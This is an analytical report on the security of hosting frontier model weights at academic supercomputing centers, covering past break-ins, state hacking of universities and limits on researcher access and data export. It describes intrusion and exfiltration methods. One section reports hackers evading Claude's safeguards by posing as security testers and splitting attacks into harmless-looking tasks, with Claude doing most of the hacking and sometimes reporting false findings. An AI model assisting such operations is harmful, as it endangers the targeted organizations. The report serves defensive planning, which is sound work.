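NSF's largest facilities, including telescopes and research ships, exist to supply data openly to scientists, so they have little reason to worry about secrecy. In its announcement of the *JASON Report on Facilities Cybersecurity*, a study by the independent science advisers known as JASON, NSF says security must assure that the data are correct and that the facility keeps running. For model weights, secrecy comes first, because a corrupted copy is easy to replace but a stolen one can't be recovered.

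US policy has favored open research since the Cold War. Under the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded, the government must classify it. The government may not otherwise restrict unclassified research unless a statute provides for it. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2010 (Aftergood, *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, 2010).

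NSDD-189 would not force a university to share a company's weights, because the weights are not a product of federally funded research and the policy expressly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work. The policy does apply to scientists' findings about the model if a federal grant paid for them. Checking that a results file contains no hidden weights is probably compatible with the policy, but letting an agency withhold unclassified findings because they are unwelcome probably is not. The policy leaves little room for controls between full openness and classification, and a weight enclave on a campus would have to operate within that limit.

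The 1985 directive relied partly on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that universities and open scientific communication had played a minor part in the transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union. That finding is weak evidence about AI weights, because a spy in 1982 could not steal the finished product of a billion-dollar project by copying a file. The broader argument for openness has held up better. According to slides from COGR, an association of research universities, JASON has since concluded that security concerns should be taken seriously but that openness is often a net benefit to national security. Open laboratories attract able people from around the world, and other scientists find mistakes sooner when they can see the data and code.

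Dart and colleagues report that a team studying the carbon-14 nucleus had waited more than a working day for a single 33 GB file to travel between two national computing centers. After both centers installed data transfer nodes, the team moved 40 TB in under three days.

The federal government hasn't chosen between protecting research and keeping it open. In the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House warns that foreign adversaries are trying to steal American technology, but wants protection that avoids "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". It also wants to attract top talent from abroad. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) notes that this is a change from the previous year's security strategy. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* still lists whether the risks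 of openness outweigh the benefits as an open issue for Congress.

Openness has a more specific value for a center hosting frontier weights, because the weights are moved there for independent study. A center that admitted only a dozen approved people would be safer, but it would recreate much of the problem of restricted access that it was meant to solve.

### Users' patience and security staff

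Guo and colleagues observe that supercomputer users tend to value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow their research. Scientists have reason to worry about slowdowns because they compete for a limited number of processor hours. NOAA's forecasting project received 14.5 million hours. If a security tool had slowed the machine by 5 percent (an invented but plausible figure), that project would have lost 725,000 of them. Guo and colleagues advise centers to measure such losses before adopting a tool, to plan security into a machine from the start and to apply different rules to different kinds of node. They also acknowledge that centers spend most of their resources on performance and that existing security tools for supercomputers are inadequate.

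Few public figures exist on security staffing at supercomputing centers, and the nearest evidence comes from other parts of research. According to findings on the website of FABRIC, a network testbed, most of the scientific software projects covered had trouble identifying, staffing or funding a security lead or project manager. Large facilities seem to do better. In Trusted CI's *Study Findings on the Security of Operational Technology in Scientific Research*, every major NSF facility the team spoke with took the security of its ordinary computers seriously, though many had weaknesses in the systems that control physical equipment. Supercomputing centers also depend on such systems for cooling and power.

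Trusted CI, a shared advisory service, has helped more than 547 NSF projects, including all the major facilities, according to Berkeley Lab. But its advice cannot replace the two dozen security staff that RAND expects at SL3, or the hundred at SL4.

Separating the weights from the rest of the center would ease the conflict with open science, because other users could work as before. A locked folder or a reserved group of nodes would not be enough. Guo and colleagues point out that a center generally can't separate administrator privileges on its storage from those on the supercomputer it serves, so whoever administers the machine can reach the files. An enclave for the weights would need its own storage, compute nodes, scheduler and administrators. The university would contribute the building, the electricity and its experience running large machines, but little of the shared system that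 makes its center useful to scientists today.

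## Break-ins at academic supercomputing centers, 2003 to 2026

Scientists who use supercomputers tend to have accounts at several centers and connect from one to another. Intruders have used those connections to move between centers for more than twenty years. Public records document three campaigns fairly fully: the Stakkato intrusions of 2003 to 2005, the attacks that took a large part of European supercomputing offline in May 2020, and the break-in at Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in November 2026. Investigators traced Stakkato to a teenager, but nobody has publicly identified the intruders of 2020 or 2026.

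### Stakkato, 2003 to 2005

On June 16, 2004, the National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping, Sweden, announced that it was disabling every account on every machine. Nixon (2004) explained in the notice to users, *Security breach*, that someone had been signing in with stolen passwords and had gained elevated privileges in a couple of cases. The passwords apparently came from Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, where users had connected to Linköping from computers the intruder already controlled. The center sent new passwords by paper mail.

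The notice does not identify the attacker, but its date and the pattern of theft fit the Stakkato campaign. *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon, 2013) describes the intruder's method. The intruder signed in with a stolen account, looked for a machine that lacked a published security fix, and exploited the flaw to gain root access, meaning full administrator powers. The intruder could then replace the machine's copy of SSH, the program researchers use to sign in to distant computers over an encrypted connection, with a version that also recorded passwords. Encryption protects passwords only as they cross the network, so it could not stop the altered program from recording them. The intruder used the recorded passwords to sign in to accounts elsewhere and repeated the process. At centers with loosely configured shared file systems, an intruder who controlled one machine could take over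 the rest almost at once.

Over 18 months, the intrusions reached more than 1,000 sites and caused millions in damage. The victims included centers in TeraGrid, an NSF-funded network of US supercomputers, as well as NASA and Cisco. The intruder took router source code from Cisco.

Linköping's staff noticed within days, but the scale of the campaign took much longer to emerge. The 2004 theft at Cisco looked like a separate incident until May 2005, when US officials acknowledged that it belonged to a wider operation by one person or a small group, according to a newspaper report that Nixon quotes. Investigators traced the intrusions to a 16-year-old in Uppsala, Sweden. A court convicted the teenager of six intrusions and imposed a suspended sentence and damages in the low tens of thousands of euros. The convictions show that a teenager could break into several sites, but not that one person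 broke into all 1,000.

The same methods still worked years later. In June 2011 an intruder planted password-recording software on Titan, a supercomputer at the University of Oslo, and the break-in was not investigated until August, nearly seven weeks later. Nixon, who helped investigate, traced the intruder to a European astrophysics facility with many compromised machines, and found three or four large astrophysics sites affected around the world. In the same period, a Dutch 16-year-old carried out another wave of password thefts that hit systems in six countries. Nixon estimated in 2013 that stolen or weak SSH credentials caused 90 percent of incidents in the research computing community, and that intruders almost always gained administrator access through known flaws that already had fixes.

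### The European shutdowns of May 2020

By 2020 many users signed in with SSH keys instead of passwords. A user creates a public key and a matching private key, copies the public key to each machine they want to reach, and keeps the private key. Anyone who has the private key can sign in as that user unless a passphrase protects it. SSH lets users leave the passphrase blank, and the administrator of the destination machine can't tell whether they have. Many users also store private keys on the supercomputers so that they can move data between centers. Files stored beside the keys list other machines the user has visited, so an intruder who finds the keys also learns where to try them.

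In May 2020, intruders moved from one supercomputing center to another. ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed to users on May 11. Over the following days, centers in Jülich, Stuttgart and Dresden, the Swiss national center and several others also went offline or cut off outside access.

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centers, separated the attacks into two clusters. In one, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to install software that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency, on the centers' processors. In the other, they moved between centers in much the same way, but EGI did not know what they wanted.

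*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives an almost hourly account of the response at the University of Bath, led by James Davenport, a mathematician. Bath's supercomputer, Balena, was small, with 400 users, half of them students, and the university had no specific plan for a security incident on it. At 23:23 on Monday, May 11, Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an e-mail about problems at ARCHER. The subject line conveyed little urgency, and colleagues began working on the problem together at 13:36 the next day. They found one account through which an intruder could have reached Balena. That evening they saw no sign that anyone had gained administrator privileges, but they blocked outgoing access as a precaution.

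By Wednesday afternoon the system administrator had changed that assessment, and at 15:27 users learned that Balena was offline. The same day Davenport discovered that the university's mail system had been marking the team's messages about the incident as spam. Late that night another center sent Bath details of two hidden files found on its own machines. One gave an intruder administrator privileges, and the other was probably a tool for altering logs.

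Bath later treated May 3 as the start of the attack period, so the intruders may have had more than a week on Balena before anyone there looked for them. The warning went from Jülich through the German and British offices of the supercomputer maker Cray to ARCHER, and then to Bath through a mailing list for the larger British centers. Davenport thought universities without a connection to that list were much worse off.

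Balena reopened on May 22, after nine days. The team had found preparations for further intrusion but no evidence showing whether the intruders had taken anything. Nobody at Bath knew how the intruders had gained administrator access, so the team could not be sure that updating the software had fixed the vulnerability. Davenport thinks the intruders used a zero-day. Six years later, the method was still unknown outside classified circles.

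Davenport also doubts that mining was the real purpose and suspects it may have been camouflage. This is reasonable, since anyone who could read files at many of Europe's leading centers could have stolen things more valuable than processor time. However, hidden administrator tools and altered logs would be as useful to a miner as to a spy, and EGI divided the incidents into two clusters, so more than one group may have been involved. If a center held frontier weights, this uncertainty would itself do serious harm, because the developer would have to assume that the weights had been copied.

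### Fugaku and Rikyu, November 2026

Fugaku, once the world's fastest supercomputer, belongs to RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, and serves universities, companies and laboratories across the country. Between November 10 and 13, 2026, someone broke in through a public web page showing the machine's operating status. The intruder then reached the internal network that runs Fugaku, took control of several servers and planted or changed scripts on some of them.

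On December 3, RIKEN reported to a committee of the education and science ministry that the intruder had exploited a combination of individual settings, and that installing security fixes would not have prevented the break-in. RIKEN had at first assumed that the intruder exploited a software flaw. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) summarizes the report.

The intruder also obtained a key that gave administrator access to servers making up Fugaku, according to the science minister's account in 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). RIKEN and the contractor that maintains the system noticed suspicious traffic on November 12. The table shows the response, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026).

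| Time in Japan | Response | Time since confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 13, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion | – |
| Nov. 13, 22:07 | It isolates the system the intruder used to get in | 5½ hours |
| Nov. 14, 04:30 | It stops Fugaku's service and blocks outside access | 12 hours |
| Nov. 14, 20:20 | It replaces the administrators' keys | 28 hours |
| Nov. 15, 16:18 | It notifies users, stops all jobs and disables every user's sign-in key | 48 hours |

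RIKEN found traces of access to the names, e-mail addresses, user IDs, postal addresses and phone numbers of 4,222 Fugaku users. The names and e-mail addresses of up to 375 users of Rikyu may also have leaked, for a total of up to 4,597 people. Rikyu is RIKEN's new supercomputer for AI research, with 1,600 Nvidia chips, and its users were in the same sign-in database. RIKEN has not reported that any passwords were stolen, or that Rikyu lost any data beyond these contact details.

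The more dangerous theft was of 430 credentials, mostly or entirely SSH private keys, that users had stored on Fugaku to reach supercomputers and cloud services elsewhere. Of these, 233 had no passphrase. The intruder tried some of the stolen credentials on other systems, but RIKEN has not disclosed which systems or whether the attempts succeeded. The intruder may also have had access to users' research files, though RIKEN has found no specific evidence that research results left the center.

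Fugaku was still closed in early December. Before reopening it, RIKEN plans to separate its public services from the management network, rebuild the affected servers and review the network's design. It has already switched off the dashboard, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026).

RIKEN had taken the ordinary precautions. Its security white paper, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」 セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (理化学研究所計算科学研究センター, 2021), describes guards, cameras, firewalls, regular scans for flaws, outside audits and an office network completely separate from Fugaku's. But the firewall allowed nearly all traffic from Fugaku to the outside, and the storage system did not encrypt users' data. Both choices are common at research centers but would be dangerous for model weights.

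If those settings were still in place in 2026, a thief who reached a weights file could have sent it out well before anyone noticed. The intruder entered on November 10, and the first sign of suspicious traffic came on November 12. RIKEN responded fairly quickly once it had confirmed the intrusion, but a response that begins after two days cannot prevent a theft that takes an hour or two over a fast research connection. A hardware cap of 10 kilobytes a second would have let out only about 2.6 gigabytes in three days, if the intruder could not get around it.

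### Two-factor sign-in after 2020

The main change to user sign-in after the 2020 attacks was a required second factor, which makes a stolen key much less useful. When ARCHER reopened, it required both an SSH key and a password. Its successor, ARCHER2, requires a key and a time-based code. The Swiss national center now issues SSH keys that expire after 24 hours, and users must pass a two-factor check to get one.

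Bath drew a different lesson, which was to make software updates easier. Its old machine ran jobs that could last a week, so staff updated the software only about once a year. The replacement has two sets of head nodes, the computers that manage the machine, so staff should be able to update one set while the other keeps working. Davenport also concluded that SSH, as universities use it, no longer suits an environment where attackers may already be inside.

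Not every center had changed its sign-in rules by 2026. RIKEN's 2021 white paper describes sign-in to Fugaku by key and mentions no second factor. On the day news of the Fugaku break-in emerged, Kyoto University decided to turn on multi-factor sign-in because it feared the stolen keys would also work on its own supercomputer, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026). Kyoto therefore still had at least one route into its supercomputer that a stolen key could open, six years after the European attacks.

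Two-factor sign-in would probably not have kept the intruder out of Fugaku, because the intruder came in through a public web page rather than a user's account. It does protect other centers, since a key stolen from Fugaku is unlikely to open an account by itself at a center that also requires a code. A center that accepts the key alone depends on Fugaku's security as well as its own. A developer choosing a host for its weights would therefore need to ask how administrators and automated services connect, since a two-factor rule that covers only scientists leaves the most powerful accounts exposed.

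Even where a second factor is required, it checks the user only at sign-in. An intruder who already controls a login node can wait for a legitimate user to enter the code and then misuse the open session. Automatic transfers between centers are a further problem because no one is present to type a code. Centers often use keys that work without a code for these transfers, and they have to restrict those keys in other ways, for instance to a single task or a single sending machine.

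Centers could also give users temporary credentials for each transfer, so that users have no reason to store private keys on a shared machine. The theft of 430 keys from Fugaku is a strong argument for doing so. RIKEN could disable its own users' sign-in keys in one step, but it could not revoke keys that other institutions accepted. It had to ask the owners of those keys, one by one, to cancel them at the other institutions.

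### What the break-ins imply about security levels

A successful break-in puts an upper limit on how good a center's defenses were that day. If a lone hacker got in, the defenses did not reliably stop lone hackers, and there is no reason to expect that they would have stopped a foreign intelligence service. Stakkato is the clearest case. Its 1,000 sites in 18 months average about half a day each, whereas RAND's SL2 is meant to stop one broadly capable person working for several weeks. The time per site varied widely, and some of the work was surely automatic or shared. Still, many centers in 2004 must have been below SL2 against this kind of attack.

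The 2020 attacks give a less precise limit on the centers' security because nobody knows who carried them out. If the intruders were criminals mining cryptocurrency, the centers they entered were probably below SL3. If a state was behind the cluster of attacks with no known purpose, those break-ins show only that the centers could not stop that state. The likely use of a zero-day doesn't show that a state was responsible, since criminal groups use zero-days too.

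The Fugaku intruder did not need an unknown software flaw, so one skilled person might have been enough. Finding a usable combination of settings can take patience, but AI is making that work easier. On November 5, days before the break-in, the Japanese government warned that attackers were scanning public websites on a large scale and were very likely using AI to study and penetrate their targets. RIKEN has not reported that the Fugaku intruder used AI. If AI now supplies much of the expertise, RAND's 2024 estimates of the people and money behind each class of attack are probably too high, and a center needs better defenses to stop the same small group.

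These limits apply to the systems the intruders entered, which were built for sharing. They don't rule out a well-isolated weight enclave at the same institution. The Fugaku case is relevant to the design of such an enclave because RIKEN's internal network was also supposed to be inaccessible to the public. Separation that depends on many individual settings can fail even when each setting looks correct, so a physical gap or a one-way link is preferable to firewall rules.

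A list of break-ins omits the centers that escaped, which are also evidence. Britain had nearly 50 academic supercomputing centers in 2020, by Davenport's count, and public accounts describe trouble at only some of them. Some of the others may have had better defenses, and some may have been lucky that none of the stolen keys belonged to their users. Crediting a center's security would require knowing that an intruder with a working key tried to get in and failed, and centers rarely publish such attempts.

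Some centers that appear to have escaped may also have had break-ins that nobody noticed. 東京大学情報基盤センター's *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021) disclosed that an intruder had administrator access for about three weeks in 2021 to a University of Tokyo server that managed users of Japan's shared supercomputing network, and may have taken some 400 encrypted passwords. Copying a few files is harder to notice than mining cryptocurrency, which is eventually discovered because it uses processors that other people are waiting for. In listing the attackers that research centers faced in 2013, Nixon gave motives for thrill-seekers, thieves of computing power and political activists, but put only a question mark beside "nation states".

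## State hacking of universities and research institutes

Public evidence of state hacking has grown considerably since 2013. US prosecutors have charged hackers who allegedly worked for China and Iran, Western governments have accused Russia, and a few victims have described the break-ins they suffered. Most of the cases involve e-mail accounts and office servers rather than supercomputers, but they show how little a state may need to spend to get into a research institution and how long it keeps trying.

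### The Mabna Institute, 2013 to 2017

Around 2013, two Iranians founded the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company that stole foreign research for Iranian universities and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to US prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, a March 2018 press release, describes how the hackers looked up a professor's research, then e-mailed the professor while posing as an academic elsewhere who had read a recent article and wanted to see others. The links in the e-mail led to a copy of the sign-in page at the professor's own university. Professors who thought they had been logged out and signed in again gave the hackers their passwords.

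The hackers tried this on more than 100,000 professors and got into about 8,000 accounts. They used the accounts through at least December 2017 to take 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses, e-books and other research data. Two websites sold the material in Iran, and one of them also sold direct access to university libraries through professors' accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) added eight defendants in August 2026 and put the victims at 144 US and 178 foreign universities. Prosecutors would still have to prove these accusations in court.

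The $3.4 billion that prosecutors also cite is what US universities spent to obtain and access such material, not what they lost. The attackers probably spent little. If the 17 defendants were most of the staff, the operation was closer in size to RAND's OC3 class (ten people) than to OC4 (100 people). A criminal group could have run the same scheme, so state-sponsored attacks aren't always sophisticated.

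The stolen data average about 100 gigabytes for each of the 322 universities. That is a tenth of a one-terabyte model, and a thief may need only that much.

### The Australian National University, 2018

The Australian National University (ANU) published a detailed report on a break-in that began in early November 2018, and iTnews' *ANU hackers built 'shadow ecosystem' to stay hidden for six weeks* gives the chronology. A senior staff member previewed an e-mail, and code inside it sent the person's sign-in details to outside addresses without the person clicking anything. The intruder used those details to enter a web server, then took over an old server that was due for retirement and had wide access to the university's network. Over two days the intruder turned the old server into a base for recording passwords and moving to other machines.

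ANU then accidentally cut the intruder off with a routine firewall change. The intruder took about two weeks to get back in and set up a second base on different machines. Staff found and disconnected the second base but treated it as an isolated event. Most of the activity ended in mid-December, about six weeks after it began. ANU noticed the first signs in April 2019, during a search for intruders, and discovered the theft on May 17, five months after most of the activity had stopped.

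The intruder in the 2018 attack on the Australian National University (ANU) targeted the systems holding staff, student and financial records, and showed no interest in research data. ANU could not determine which records the intruder had copied, or who was responsible. Times Higher Education's *Personal data seized in Australian National University hack* notes that an earlier breach at ANU had reportedly lasted for months and was blamed on Chinese hackers. ANU's head, Brian Schmidt, said staff would have missed the second breach without the upgrades that followed the first. A state may well have been behind the 2018 attack, but nobody has shown this publicly.

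### COVID-19 research, 2020 and 2021

In April 2026, Italy extradited a Chinese hacker, Xu Zewei, to the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes Xu's alleged exchanges with an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In these exchanges, Xu confirmed on February 19, 2020, that he had broken into the network of a Texas research university. Three days later, the officer told him to open the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists, and Xu later reported that he had the mailboxes' contents.

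Xu worked for a private company. According to the department, many such contractors break into any vulnerable computer they can find, then look for information to sell to the Chinese government. From late 2020, Xu and a colleague allegedly exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software, as part of a campaign that compromised more than 12,700 US organizations, including a second Texas university. Microsoft exposed the campaign in March 2021, and companies released fixes and detection tools. At the end of that month, hundreds of US servers still contained web shells, programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. A university that decides to host frontier weights should therefore consider that a contractor may already have access to its network and be looking for a buyer.

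The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, from July 2020, describes an earlier indictment that covers an even longer campaign. Over more than ten years, the pair stole from hundreds of victims, sometimes for the ministry and sometimes for their own profit, according to the department. They mostly used publicly known flaws, some so new that many victims had not yet installed the fix. They often returned to the same victims, sometimes years later. Investigators first found the hacking at the Hanford Site, an Energy Department facility in Washington State. On COVID-19 research, the department said only that the two had probed companies' networks for weaknesses.

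They also packed stolen files into encrypted archives and renamed the archives to look like image files. The same methods could defeat software that searches outgoing traffic for weights, but not a hardware cap on outbound data.

Russia also targeted vaccine research. In its *Advisory* (2020), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accused the hacking group APT29 of using custom malware against vaccine developers in Britain, Canada and the United States. British and Canadian agencies judged the group "almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services", and the NSA agreed. Officials thought Russia wanted to speed up its own vaccine and suggested that the attacks had only limited success, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020).

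### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft software for sharing documents, and many organizations run it on their own servers. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to exploit two flaws in it to July 7 and identifies three groups based in China that used them. Two work for the state, and one of these, Violet Typhoon, regularly spies on universities and think tanks. The third used the flaws to spread ransomware.

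On July 18 the attacks reached the US Energy Department, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A department spokesman quoted by Cyber Daily called the flaw a zero-day and said the attacks affected only a few systems, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud, where SharePoint did not have the flaw. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. Microsoft did not say which of the groups had entered the agency.

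The attackers also stole cryptographic keys from SharePoint servers. These keys still worked after customers installed the fix, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well.

Suspected Russian hackers had targeted the same agency in 2020 (Fortune, 2020), and that attack also affected unclassified systems. The department found the malware only on business networks, according to Security Magazine's *Hackers accessed systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration*. The two cases suggest that separating classified systems from office networks works, but both assessments came early in the investigations, and the government might not disclose a classified loss.

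### Chinese campaigns reported in 2026

In June 2026, Google reported that a China-linked group had spent more than a year stealing data from US and Canadian academic, medical and military research institutions before anyone detected it. The group was active from September 2023 to November 2025 (Vicens, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*). It was looking for work on artificial intelligence as well as military strategy, unmanned vehicles and medicine. Google did not name the victims.

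Another campaign began in May 2026 and focused on physics and engineering departments. SC Media's *Suspected Chinese spies target universities with Roundcube exploit* (2026) describes e-mails that stole a user's password and open session as soon as the user read them in Roundcube, a webmail program. The security company Proofpoint saw fewer than ten universities attacked directly but estimated the total could be in the dozens. The e-mails exploited two flaws with catalog numbers from 2024 and 2025, so fixes had probably been available for some time. Physicists and engineers are heavy users of supercomputers, and their mailboxes could help an intruder reach a computing center.

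### From papers and mailboxes to a weights file

None of these campaigns is known to have taken the weights of a frontier model. A thief can gather papers from many poorly protected accounts, and half a collection is still useful. To steal weights, however, a thief needs a large part of one particular file, which is stored in a few places. The table compares what the intruders wanted with what their methods imply for a center that hosts weights.

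| Campaign | Attribution | What the intruders wanted | What carries over to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mabna, 2013–2017 | Iran, in a US indictment | Papers, theses and e-books | Staff will give passwords to a convincing stranger, so a password alone must never open a weight enclave |
| ANU, 2018 | None | Personal and financial records | An intruder can cross ordinary machines to reach one protected group of systems |
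| COVID-19 research, 2020–2021 | China, in US indictments; Russia, by three governments | Researchers' e-mail and vaccine data | A state can pick a specific target within days of a break-in |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Three groups based in China, by Microsoft | Server keys and further access; ransom for one group | A fix does not remove an intruder who already has the keys |
| Research institutions, 2023–2025 | A China-linked group, by Google | Defense, AI and medical research | An intruder may be in place long before the weights arrive |

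The cases are less informative about how hard a state would try to defeat strong defenses. Most of the victims were easy to hack, so the attackers had no reason to use their best methods. Frontier weights are also worth far more than a professor's library access, so a center cannot assume that states would put as little effort into stealing them.

### AI-assisted intrusion

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that the group broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defenses, and divided each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped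 networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

Claude did 80 to 90 percent of this work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and use it to get in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at once. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results.

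If AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in an operation by an attacker in RAND's OC4 class, 10 to 20 people, close to the size of an OC3 group, could replace 100. The actual reduction would be smaller, because an OC4 operation also includes spying and physical break-ins that a coding agent can't carry out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how far the use of AI in hacking had spread by August 2026. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard (also called APT29), had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rewrite it until they no longer did. Criminals connected to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data, about the size of a frontier model, from a technology provider. In another break-in, they used one stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to gain full control of the victim's cloud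 systems in roughly three hours.

Skill in exploiting software flaws is spreading as well. According to CyberScoop, the same Anthropic report describes an "exploit foundry" in which Chinese undergraduates turned flaws into usable attacks. States are gaining skill too. Jones (2026) reports in *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign* that researchers suspect a China-linked hacker who stole thousands of documents over several months used language models to write custom tools.

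### State-level skill outside states

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. The evidence supports this conclusion for attacks over the internet on ordinary companies. The evidence is less clear for well-defended targets, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, sees only the use of its own models and doesn't report how often attacks failed. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so they don't show the limit of what an attacker could do with AI.

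States keep other advantages, such as the ability to place an employee inside a target, tamper with a chip in a factory or cross an air gap. Claude did none of these things in the cases above. These advantages matter less against a research center connected to the internet, since an attacker may not need them. Such a center should now expect criminals to match much of what a standard state operation could do over a network in 2024. States would still be the greatest danger to an isolated weight enclave.

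Anthropic replies that defenders can use the same tools, and says its own investigators relied on Claude to analyze the Chinese campaign. Such tools could help with some of the failures at research institutions. ANU's staff found the intruder's second base but did not connect it to a larger attack. An AI system that compared each alert with months of network records might have made that connection. Another system could search for dangerous combinations of settings, like the one that allowed the Fugaku break-in, before an attacker finds them.

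However, a center that finds a problem still has to test each fix and may have to interrupt calculations to install it, while attackers can try a new method immediately and lose little if it fails. The Russian group also rewrites its malware automatically, which makes each new detection rule less useful. AI probably helps defenders most inside a weight enclave, where the host decides which programs run and can have AI examine all of them before the weights arrive. This is harder on a shared supercomputer, where users bring in new code every day.

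## Outside researchers running their own code next to the weights

A research host lets some outsiders in on purpose, because the most in-depth studies of a model run the researcher's own program on the machine where the weights are readable. A state that recruits one of these researchers or steals one of their accounts is already past the network defenses, whereas the hackers in the cases above had to find a way in.

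### From prompts to a free session

A host can offer access in four broad forms, from the most restricted to the freest.

| Access | What the researcher can study | What a hostile user could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Behavior, capabilities, refusals and ways around them | The model's answers, in bulk |
| A fixed menu of approved operations | Internal activity at chosen points, the effect of changing it, standard fine-tuning | Details of the design, and perhaps some weights worked out from internal activity |
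| Submitted experiments, reviewed before running | Almost anything, including new methods, after a delay | Whatever the reviewers miss in the code or the results |
| A free interactive session | Anything, at full speed | Every file the session can read, up to the limit on output |

Limiting researchers to prompting the model poses the least risk to the host, but they can't try every possible input. Charnock and colleagues add that prompting has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

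NDIF, a research service, already lets scientists elsewhere run experiments on large open models that it hosts. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the researcher writes an experiment on their own computer, and software turns it into a graph of operations at particular points in the model. The service runs the graph on its own copy of the model and returns the values the researcher asked to save. A center hosting closed weights could check each operation against an approved list. But NDIF's models are free to download, so its record doesn't show that this method would keep weights secret.

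A model's internal activity can also reveal its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by tables of weights, and someone who sees enough inputs and outputs of one multiplication can solve for the table. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering parts of a model this way. The thief generally needs about as much data as the table contains, so a strict output limit also slows this kind of theft.

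OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used the third form of access, and the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Once the model and the questions were in place, the evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. But the trial tested only the procedure. It used GPT-2 (a small model that OpenAI released in 2019) and a published set of biology questions in place of secret material, so nobody had a reason to attack it.

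Supercomputer users currently work in free sessions. They type a command, look at the result and decide what to try next, which is as useful to a thief as to a researcher.

### Why the analysis has to stay inside

The slow outbound limit on a weight enclave rules out sending home raw records of internal activity. For a model with 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the record comes to:

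100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,276,800 bytes, or about 3.3 MB per token

A record of the model's internal activity over about 305,000 tokens would take up as much space as a 1 TB weight file. An evaluation with 150 answers of 2,000 tokens each produces nearly that many tokens, and a researcher could run it in a morning. If the host let researchers export such records, a thief could export the weights instead. Inspecting the files would be a weak defense, because weights and activity are both long rows of numbers and a thief could disguise the weights as activity.

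The table shows how long various results from this model would take to leave at 10 kB a second.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full activity for one token | 3.3 MB | 5.5 minutes |
| Full activity for one answer of 2,000 tokens | 6.6 GB | 7.6 days |
| Full activity for 300,000 tokens | 983 GB | 3.1 years |
| A probe for one layer | 33 kB | 3 seconds |
| A dictionary of a million features for one layer | 66 GB | 76 days |

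A probe is a simple test that detects one property from a layer's activity, such as whether the model is treating a statement as false. Training one on 300,000 tokens uses 9.8 GB of activity from that layer, but a researcher who trains it inside the enclave needs to take out only 33 kB. A dictionary, which breaks activity down into recognizable features, is larger and would have to stay inside with the data. The cap therefore allows a good deal of interpretability research, if the researcher's programs can run next to the weights.

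### Leaks between users of the same machine

Once outside researchers' programs are running, the host depends on the barriers between them and the rest of the machine. Many of these barriers are ordinary software, such as the operating system, file permissions and the driver that divides a GPU (the chip that runs most AI models) among several users. The flaws that gave intruders administrator access at academic centers would work just as well for a visiting scientist with a valid account.

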